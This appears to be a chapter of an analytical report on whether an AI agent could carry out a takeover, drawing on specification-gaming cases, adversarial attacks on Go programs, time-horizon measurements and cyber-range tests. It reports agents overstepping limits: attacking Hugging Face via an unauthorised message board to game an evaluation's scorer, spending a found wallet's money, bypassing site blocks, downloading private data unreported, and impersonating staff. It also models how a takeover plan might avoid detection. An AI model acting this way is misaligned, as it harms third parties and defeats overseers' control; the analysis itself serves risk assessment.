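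### A radio that nobody designed

Other programs have succeeded by using something their designers had not considered. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady, repeating signal. The program connected ten transistors in different ways on a reconfigurable circuit board, tested each circuit, and combined and varied those that scored best. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but the program had no capacitors to use.

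Half of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator. Some of the other high-scoring circuits didn't oscillate steadily. They had become radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, using the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial, although nobody had listed the tracks or the radio waves among the available parts.

This is a good example of a rich domain, since a designer trying to list every possible solution would almost certainly have missed this one. The search also needed a lot of help. In early experiments, Layzell rewarded only proper oscillation, and the program made no progress because a random circuit almost never oscillates. He then rewarded any strong output, even noise. This gave the program a series of small improvements to follow, like the clicks of Simon's faulty safe, but it also created the loophole that let the radio score well.

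Each circuit took about eight milliseconds to set up and test, so the program lost little time on bad ones and could try 100,000 in under a quarter of an hour. The successful circuits were often fragile. One stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, and replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change a circuit's frequency by 30 per cent.

### Loopholes in the rules

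*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of this kind from researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures. Karl Sims wanted creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved into tall towers that fell over. Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would gently stop aircraft as they landed on a ship. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. The controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and the simulator recorded it as zero.

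In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to expand their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

Feldt's controller got a perfect score by exploiting an error in the simulator, but it would have killed the pilot. The five-in-a-row player won by crashing its opponent's computer, which counted as a forfeit. An AI planning a takeover would need discoveries that work in the real world, as the five-in-a-row player's did, but a search inside an imperfect model can easily produce ones that work only in the model. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which an agent learned the video game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The agent found a way of moving that prevented the monsters' fireballs from forming,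 which was impossible in the real game.

In all these searches, failed candidates wasted little more than computing time. The stories are also a selected sample. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection, and researchers had no reason to submit the many runs in which nothing surprising happened. The collection is convincing evidence that optimisers can find options their designers missed, but it doesn't show how often they do so, or how often they overlook an option that was there.

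Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI kept a better record of one search in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Simulated hiders and seekers played hide-and-seek among movable boxes, walls and ramps. They received rewards only for hiding or finding, not for exploring or using the objects. For the first 25 million or so games, they mostly ran and chased. Then the hiders began building shelters, and after another 75 million games the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach, after about 132 million games and 34 hours of training in total. At one minute per game, that many games would take about 250 years of continuous play.

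Later still, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the shelter, which was possible only because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Each new strategy was a response to an opponent's last one, so the agents had a reason to keep searching. But every game started over, so a seeker could fail and try again.

Dharna and colleagues report 26 more cases, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, and conclude that systems built on large language models still exploit loopholes in this way. These systems also start with a lot of human knowledge, so they may need far fewer trials.

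### Playing without a queen

An AI attempting a takeover would probably begin with far fewer resources than its opponents. Chess odds games, in which the stronger player starts with some pieces missing, are a traditional way to study such a disadvantage.

An amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100 played a series of odds games against Stockfish 14, whose estimated rating was about 3,550. According to the rating formula, his chance of winning a normal game was about one in 1.3 million.

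| Missing from Stockfish's side | The amateur's record |
|---|---|
| A knight | Lost every game he tried |
| A rook | First draw after about 20 games, and first win about 30 games later |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| The queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |

When he had an extra queen, he just avoided large blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Each exchange left the engine with fewer pieces it could use to trick him.

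A rook is nominally worth only slightly less than two bishops, but an extra rook helped Stockfish's opponent much less than two extra bishops did. A rook starts in a corner and usually joins the game late, and by then Stockfish had often won back the lost material. An advantage in resources is therefore worth less if its owner is slow to use it, which might also be true of an army that takes a month to respond.

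Resources are also worth less to a player who doesn't know how to use them. As a child, the same amateur sometimes lost to his father even with an extra queen. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, but only about 50 to an average eight-year-old. At least one grandmaster has won 80 per cent of his games against Komodo, another superhuman engine, when it played without one of its knights.

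These results seemed to show that modest odds were enough for strong human players to win. But engines such as Stockfish choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well. When such an engine is a queen down, it evaluates every move as losing, and little in that evaluation favours the move most likely to confuse a person. Volunteers on the open-source Leela Chess Zero project later produced versions of their engine for odds games. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated.

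The odds versions of Leela are much harder to beat. Playing without a knight, Leela has won fast games against grandmasters. Without a queen, it beats many club players who would easily beat Stockfish at the same odds. Grandmasters still usually win when Leela starts without its queen, and people do better with more time to think.

Some people take odds games as evidence that intelligence can overcome large deficits, and others as evidence that a large enough material advantage wins anyway. Both are right about chess. A superhuman engine can beat a beginner from almost any reasonable starting position, but no engine can win with a lone king. People disagree about where an AI takeover would fall between these extremes. Chess can't resolve that disagreement, because nobody knows how many resources an AI would start with or how well governments would use theirs.

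Leela is a reason to be cautious about estimates of what an AI can't do. The amateur's record was a fair measure of Stockfish at those odds, but a poor measure of how well an engine could play. Someone who had used that record to choose a safe handicap would have chosen one that was too small. The real world also gives a skilled player more ways to recover than chess does. Cortés, for example, was able to recruit most of his army after he landed. But people could respond to a takeover attempt by switching off the computers it depends on, an option with no equivalent in chess.

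### An amateur beats a superhuman Go program

By 2022, Go seemed to be a clear case of Assumption 6. KataGo, a free program that uses AlphaZero's methods, was far stronger than any human player. That year, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it.

An adversarial program played millions of games against a fixed copy of KataGo, which didn't learn from its losses. In the final version of the study, the adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved.

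The adversary beat KataGo but was otherwise a poor player, losing to human amateurs whom KataGo beats easily. In early 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the same trick to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training. In 2024, several of the same researchers tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some defences worked against known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same trick, so knowing the general form of the weakness was not enough to remove it.

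These results are a problem for Assumption 6 if "advanced" means highly skilled by ordinary tests. An agent could outperform every human expert and still lose to a much weaker opponent that had found its blind spot. A perfect player would have no blind spots, so a supporter can reply that KataGo was not advanced enough. But before anyone found KataGo's blind spot, people would have rated it as overwhelmingly superior and would not have known that it fell short.

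Wang and colleagues had an advantage over their opponent because they had a copy of it and could run it as often as they liked. The developers of an AI agent have a similar advantage, since they can test copies of it in millions of invented situations, whereas the agent can't run copies of the world's governments. This advantage would shrink if the defenders relied on AI systems that the agent could copy, because the agent could then search for those systems' weaknesses in private, as the Go researchers did.

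### When better players don't always win

A game is *transitive* if A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Chess ratings work well because chess is nearly transitive, and Jones notes that ratings would be useless for rock-paper-scissors, where the moves beat each other in a cycle. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues asked how common such cycles are in games people actually play.

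They proved that long cycles exist in a very wide class of games. Suppose each player can use its moves to send the other n bits of information while either side could still win. Each strategy can then begin by sending a code that identifies it. Once the players know whom they face, they can follow any table of results, with one of them losing on purpose. We can choose a table that puts 2^n strategies in a single cycle. In Go, the players could use half of the board to send messages of at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1,000 strategies.

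Most of these strategies lose on purpose, so nobody would play them. To study more realistic play, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 players for each of several games by varying how deeply a program searched. Some of these players tried to lose. They found the most cycles among players of medium strength, and fewer among the very weak and the very strong. A plot with strength as its height and the amount of cycling as its width is shaped like a spinning top.

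The narrow upper part of the spinning top supports Assumption 6, because it suggests that differences in style matter less as players improve, and that the stronger player then usually wins. KataGo is far above human level but still not strong enough for this to hold against an opponent trained to exploit it. Human players also found exploits against OpenAI Five, which had beaten champions at the video game Dota 2.

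Not every game has this shape. In Colonel Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. Any fixed division loses to some other division, so a good player has to choose unpredictably. Czarnecki and colleagues found that the number of strategies a player needs keeps growing as play improves. Even a perfect player has no advantage against an opponent who randomises correctly among these strategies.

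People chose the games with the spinning-top shape because practice makes them better at winning. The contest for the world's infrastructure wasn't chosen that way, so it may not have the same shape. Parts of it may be more like Blotto, since both sides have to decide what to attack or protect without knowing where the other will concentrate its effort. If so, the more skilled side would win less reliably than in chess.

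The same experiments suggest how to train a player without weaknesses. A program that trained against only a few opponents kept learning to beat new ones while becoming vulnerable to old ones. With a large enough group of opponents, it reached the strongest strategies in most of the games with the spinning-top shape. DeepMind used this idea for AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, by training special opponents to look for its weaknesses. An agent planning a takeover would have no comparable group of defenders to train against.

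### What a game leaves out

Some obvious differences between games and the world have mattered less than people expected. AlphaZero had to be given the exact rules, but DeepMind's MuZero (2019) learned its own model of each game and matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. Most famous results are in two-player games, but the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where opponents' cards are hidden.

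MuZero still learned from millions of games in which it could correct its mistakes against the real rules, which never changed. The rules of a takeover would include how officials react to a threat they have never seen, and those rules could change as soon as somebody noticed the attempt. Pluribus played against people who were all trying to win chips, and nobody could join partway through a hand. A takeover would involve billions of people with different aims, who could form alliances, change sides or refuse to take part.

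Trials would also take a long time. The hide-and-seek agents needed about 100 million games to learn to use ramps, whereas an agent in the real world might need weeks to learn whether one company would let it manage the company's accounts. It could skip some trials by learning from human history, but only for steps that people have managed before.

Finally, an agent could practise earning money or persuading strangers much as AlphaZero practised chess, but it could not practise a whole takeover this way. AlphaZero could start a new game after each loss, whereas after a failed takeover attempt the agent's opponents would know what to look for in the next one.

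## What do today's AI agents find when they can act on real systems?

AI agents built on large language models start with so much human knowledge that they can work on computer systems they have never practised on. In 2026, such agents broke into simulated networks that specialists had worked hard to secure, and into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. They also failed at many ordinary tasks that take a person an afternoon.

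### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on mostly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *50 per cent time horizon* is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 12 hours, however long the model itself takes.

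METR fits a curve to the results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. We can write the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b measures how quickly success falls off. If b is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of h, and the 99 per cent horizon is about a hundredth of h.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, roughly fits this pattern. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives it a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80 per cent horizon at 4 hours. On the same curve, it would reach 99 per cent success only on tasks of about ten minutes, though the curve may not hold that far from the data. The gap between the 50 and 99 per cent horizons is important for takeover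 because an agent that gets only one attempt needs the parts of its plan to work nearly every time.

The 50 per cent horizon of the best models has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But some doublings are easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. It was therefore much easier for models to extend their horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

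The newest estimates are the least reliable. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was released weeks later, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too low, but she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

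The interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people 8 hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, the results can't distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. METR also had to guess the human times for many of the longest tasks. Measuring human times on long tasks would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

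The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), a LessWrong contributor, redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

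### Thirty-two steps through a company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures more directly how well agents carry out long plans. It has them attack simulated computer networks called *cyber ranges*. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI has since built harder ranges.

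| Range | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every run it finished |
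| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three successes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while gentic.news reports two. The difference hardly matters with so few attempts, because even six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 26 and 88 per cent.

If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that completed all of them 30 per cent of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3 per cent of the time. An agent that completed them all 60 per cent of the time would succeed at each step about 98.4 per cent of the time. So a small improvement in reliability at each step can double the completion rate of a long plan. But the second agent would complete a plan with 320 such steps only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

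The agents probably weren't that reliable at individual steps, because an agent in a cyber range can usually retry a failed step. Whether a long plan is feasible therefore depends on how many mistakes the agent can make without failing, and on a weakly defended network it can make a lot.

### A network with no planted way in

AISI's Zero Energy range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and an agent has to gain administrative control of the research part of its network. AISI deliberately left out the kind of route to success that it had put in The Last Ones for agents to find, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity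 test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts on the range, including the first time AISI used it. This is strong evidence that the model's true success rate in the same conditions is above about 78 per cent. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

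Zero Energy is probably the best current evidence for a small version of Assumption 5. Nobody had shown that a route existed, and specialists had tried to make sure there wasn't one, but the network was still insecure. The agents also had no series of planted clues to follow. AISI says the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, and that it had not seen this behaviour in earlier ranges.

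The models had several advantages. AISI disabled their safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The simulated computers lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had switched off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the agents an easier starting position than AISI had intended. The result is still relevant, because real networks contain mistakes too, and attackers succeed by finding the ones that the owners missed.

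A bigger limitation is that Zero Energy had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system to investigate alarms or remove the intruder. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help, because many of those networks are less secure than they should be.

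AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), since better tools or a larger budget could improve them. But when the testing company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra security problems in real software and hardware, it solved none at the top level of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63 per cent on easy problems, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 14, 15 and 17 per cent on those three levels and also solved none at the top.

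### Routes that nobody had asked for

AISI had asked the agents to attack Zero Energy. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of cybersecurity problems attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

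According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the agents ended up running their own code on part of Hugging Face's live service. METR concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than in stealing the answers. If that is right, the 700 agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on the evaluation.

Karnofsky's argument about huge numbers of AI workers assumed that the copies would coordinate. The agents in this breach did coordinate, for several days and without being told to. But they were all working on the same evaluation, so they had an obvious shared interest. It is less clear whether copies with different tasks and owners would cooperate in the same way.

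In AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents with live internet access took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, counts 19 actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents in AISI's tests, so some runs presumably included more than one. The test conditions were permissive, and agents doing office work would probably overstep less often.

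AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), an article in The Next Web, reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks went through software that the simulated victims relied on.

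Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI had described Astra as better than its predecessor at "respecting task boundaries". That description may be compatible with AISI's results, because AISI's percentages count completed attacks. Sol might have started as many attacks as Astra and failed at more of them. If so, Astra's higher figure reflects greater skill rather than a greater willingness to break rules, though a more skilled agent is still more dangerous to the people it attacks.

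OpenAI keeps a public list of unauthorised behaviour by its agents. The list had reached 19 incidents when Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* described four new entries, all from June 2026. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent the owner's money on something its task required. In another, an agent that was supposed to look for public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data without telling its evaluators. A third agent got around a block on a government website to download 24 years of data on hospital beds.

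A takeover plan would probably include getting money and access, so these incidents resemble small parts of one. But each agent sought only what it needed for its assigned task, and as far as anyone knows, none kept the money or access for later use. The remaining case is the most worrying in this respect. An agent was told to stay off the internet but used outside services anyway. It kept developing this method after it had found another way to answer the question, and even after the task had ended.

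OpenAI found three of these four cases only in August or September. Cohen thinks any takeover scheme has to go unnoticed for a while, and several agents went unnoticed for two or three months. They were doing fairly little, though, and an agent acquiring a power company would attract more attention than one reading a database. Hugging Face disclosed its breach three days after it ended, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

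We can't conclude from the list that people usually catch agents that overstep, because it includes only incidents that people eventually discovered. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* notes that monitoring was lacking in all of the documented cases, and the experts it consulted think similar incidents could be happening inside businesses without their knowledge.

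Agents can also keep searching when there is nothing to find. In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up. About 40 of them searched the website of Epoch AI, the organisation that runs the real mathematics test. In three hours, they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up and 487 messages to its staff, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Some pretended to be employees. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

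Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. The agents found ingenious ways around obstacles but were bad at recognising that the whole task was hopeless. A planner that can't tell a hard problem from an impossible one could spend a long time on a takeover plan that could never work, and it would probably alert people while doing so.

### Longer tasks, but not reliable ones

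AI companies have begun to publish how well agents do at their own research, where the tasks are messier than in a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete tasks without human help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is fast progress, but even in October, agents failed or needed help with most tasks of either length. They did best at monitoring the training of new models (79 per cent success) and much worse at writing the code that runs finished models (25 per cent).

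If we fit the earlier curve to these figures, using about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths, the 50 per cent horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It therefore doubled roughly every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16. The agents became much more likely to complete a long task, but the length of task they could complete dependably hardly increased. This is a rough calculation from two points on each curve. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have started giving agents different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

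Naam reaches a similar conclusion by his own method. He estimates that the 80 per cent horizon for real research work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after correcting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark extrapolations give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

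Some of this gap comes from how METR defines human time. The times come from skilled people who are new to a task, and an expert who works on the same code every day may be up to ten times as fast. That would explain at most a tenfold difference, and the gap is 33-fold.

Agents have particular trouble with judgement. OpenAI's researchers report weaknesses in planning experiments and choosing research directions. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

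Other tests gave similar results. In November 2026, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, one task was to design a new test for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested on one of the questions, did no better.

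A takeover plan would also require an agent to manage money and suppliers for months. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson tested this on a small scale in *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that collapsed. Some agents misread a delivery date or forgot an order, and their mistakes then compounded. The collapses didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so more memory alone would not have prevented them.

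Those models are old by now. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year on a later version of the test. Andon Labs, which runs the test, estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. So an agent could by then stay on course for that long, but its plan was still far from a good one.

### From break-ins to takeover

The best reason to extrapolate from these results is that well-informed people keep underestimating later ones. Cotra expected her forecast to hold for a year, but it looked too low within two months. AISI expected Zero Energy to outlast every model of 2026. AI agents went from first completing a weakly defended range to succeeding twelve times in a row on a hardened one in only eight months.

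If the trend in time horizons continued at the recent rate, they would grow from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work, in seven doublings, which would take 28 months. If Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate by a factor of 33, making up the difference would take about five more doublings, or another 20 months, provided the gap stops growing. On this view, the failures in OpenAI's figures are a reason to expect takeover-capable agents a couple of years later, not a reason to think they won't arrive.

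Progress could also speed up as AI takes over more of its own development. In November 2026, METR reported that development at Anthropic, as measured by test scores, was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the reaction. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months an AI disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Cotra thinks systems produced by this kind of feedback could very easily overpower human civilisation.

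Others who take the danger seriously expect it to take longer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considers people losing control of the future in 2027 realistic but unlikely, and worries that some forecasters are overreacting. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version of METR's report, so outsiders can't check how much of the speed-up came from AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that extra spending appears to explain much of the speed-up.

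The best argument against extrapolating is that progress has been fastest in work that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests or an intruder has gained administrative control. Developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of these tasks and reward successes automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

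A program can check whether a break-in succeeded, so agents will probably keep getting better at entering computer systems that their owners consider secure. Nobody can train an agent in the same way to keep control of a country's infrastructure, because no program can score the attempt. A 2,000-hour horizon on software tasks might therefore be weak evidence that an agent could do it. The results on judgement suggest that skill at checkable work doesn't automatically carry over to other work, although training in one area may still improve another.

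Someone who expects takeover could reply that agents might need little besides break-ins, because computers control power stations, banks and ports. That argument depends on whether controlling the computers is enough to control the infrastructure. Staff can disconnect a power station from the network and run it by hand, but Zero Energy had no staff who could do this.

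## Would a plan hold up in a world that is hard to predict and fights back?

An agent that took over a power station's computers would have to guess whether the staff would disconnect them, and then how the police, the government and the station's customers would respond. No planner, however intelligent, can make all such predictions reliably. The agent's opponents would also try to make themselves harder to predict.

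### Twelve bounces of a pinball

A system is *chaotic* if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially with time. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives a simple example. Each time the ball hits a disk on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. Twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by 5^12, or about 240 million, so an uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk. After that, nobody can predict which way the ball will go.

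Measuring the ball's starting position a million times more precisely would let a planner predict only eight or nine more bounces. More computing power can't make up for the missing information. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the weather as another example. Simulations predict it fairly well a few days ahead, but beyond about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the location's historical climate. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, even a superintelligence would struggle to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

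But a planner can often predict averages when it can't predict individual events. For example, January in London will probably be colder than July, even though nobody knows whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. Similarly, an agent might have a good idea of how many employees in a thousand will reply to a message without knowing how any one of them will respond. This works less well if the averages themselves change unpredictably, which Heninger and Johnson say happens in some chaotic systems. It might also happen in a society that had just discovered an attempted takeover.

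*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) accepts that prediction has real limits, but points out that people may be far from reaching them. It cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who describe poker and warfare as very uncertain activities in which good moves still reliably improve the chance of success. A takeover attempt would probably be similar, so the agent could benefit from choosing better moves even if it had little idea how events would unfold.

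### Some answers take years to get

People become expert at tasks that give them quick, clear feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews research in which weather forecasters and chess masters performed well, while intelligence analysts and parole officers did not. An intelligence analyst may face a different problem each time and never learn whether the last answer was right. An agent would have the same trouble learning how governments respond to a takeover attempt.

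Thinking faster doesn't make the world respond faster. Suppose an agent has to answer 20 questions, such as whether a new ally is reliable. If each takes three months and depends on the previous answer, the agent will need five years, even if its own thinking takes no time. It could answer independent questions simultaneously and look up others in historical records. It could also run simulations, but these can't supply facts about the world that nobody has measured. Meanwhile, people would have five years to notice the agent and improve their defences.

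The paper still concludes that an AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. This means only that we can't rule out such a rapid rise, which may be unlikely. To rise that quickly, the agent would need a plan that relied on very little slow-to-gather information, or it would have to gather that information beforehand while doing ordinary work.

### Correcting course

A planner doesn't have to predict everything in advance. A driver can't foresee each gust of wind but can stay in the lane by steering. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the better an AI agent can control what happens, the less it needs accurate long-range forecasts. Another, on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, suggests that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. *Chaos alone is no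 bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do, but argues that these limits wouldn't stop it from outsmarting humanity.

Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and the agent completes each one 95 per cent of the time. If any failure ruins the plan, it succeeds about 8 per cent of the time (0.95^50). If the agent can repair nine failures in ten, each step fails for good only 0.5 per cent of the time, and the plan succeeds about 78 per cent of the time (0.995^50).

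Repair is harder when a failure exposes the plan. An intruder who types the wrong password loses a few seconds if nobody notices, but if an alarm goes off, the owner may change every password. Suppose the agent can still repair its first failure nine times in ten, but that failure alerts the defenders. From then on, the agent gets through each step only 90 per cent of the time, even with repairs. The whole plan then succeeds about 14 per cent of the time, so repair loses most of its benefit.

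Some failures would reveal little about the agent's plan. A bank that refuses a loan has no reason to suspect a takeover, and people might mistake an early break-in for ordinary crime. Later failures would be harder to explain away, because the agent would be trying to control things that no ordinary business or criminal needs.

### Does intelligence help with long-term strategy?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with short-term tasks. They count writing a program or designing a bridge as short-term, because other people can judge the result on its own merits, and leading a company or a country as long-term, because nobody can be confident that a strategy is good until the organisation has tried it. Prediction gets harder further into the future, so they expect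 that over a long enough horizon a brilliant planner will do no better than somebody using simple rules.

Barak and Edelman also think that a scheming AI would face people with powerful AI tools that have only short-term goals, such as programs that write secure software, which is not the contest people usually imagine. They suggest imagining two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and doubt that the first would have a decisive advantage. A page on the AI Impacts wiki discusses the same possibility, that people with narrow AI would not be at much of a disadvantage if they were already near the limit on many skills.

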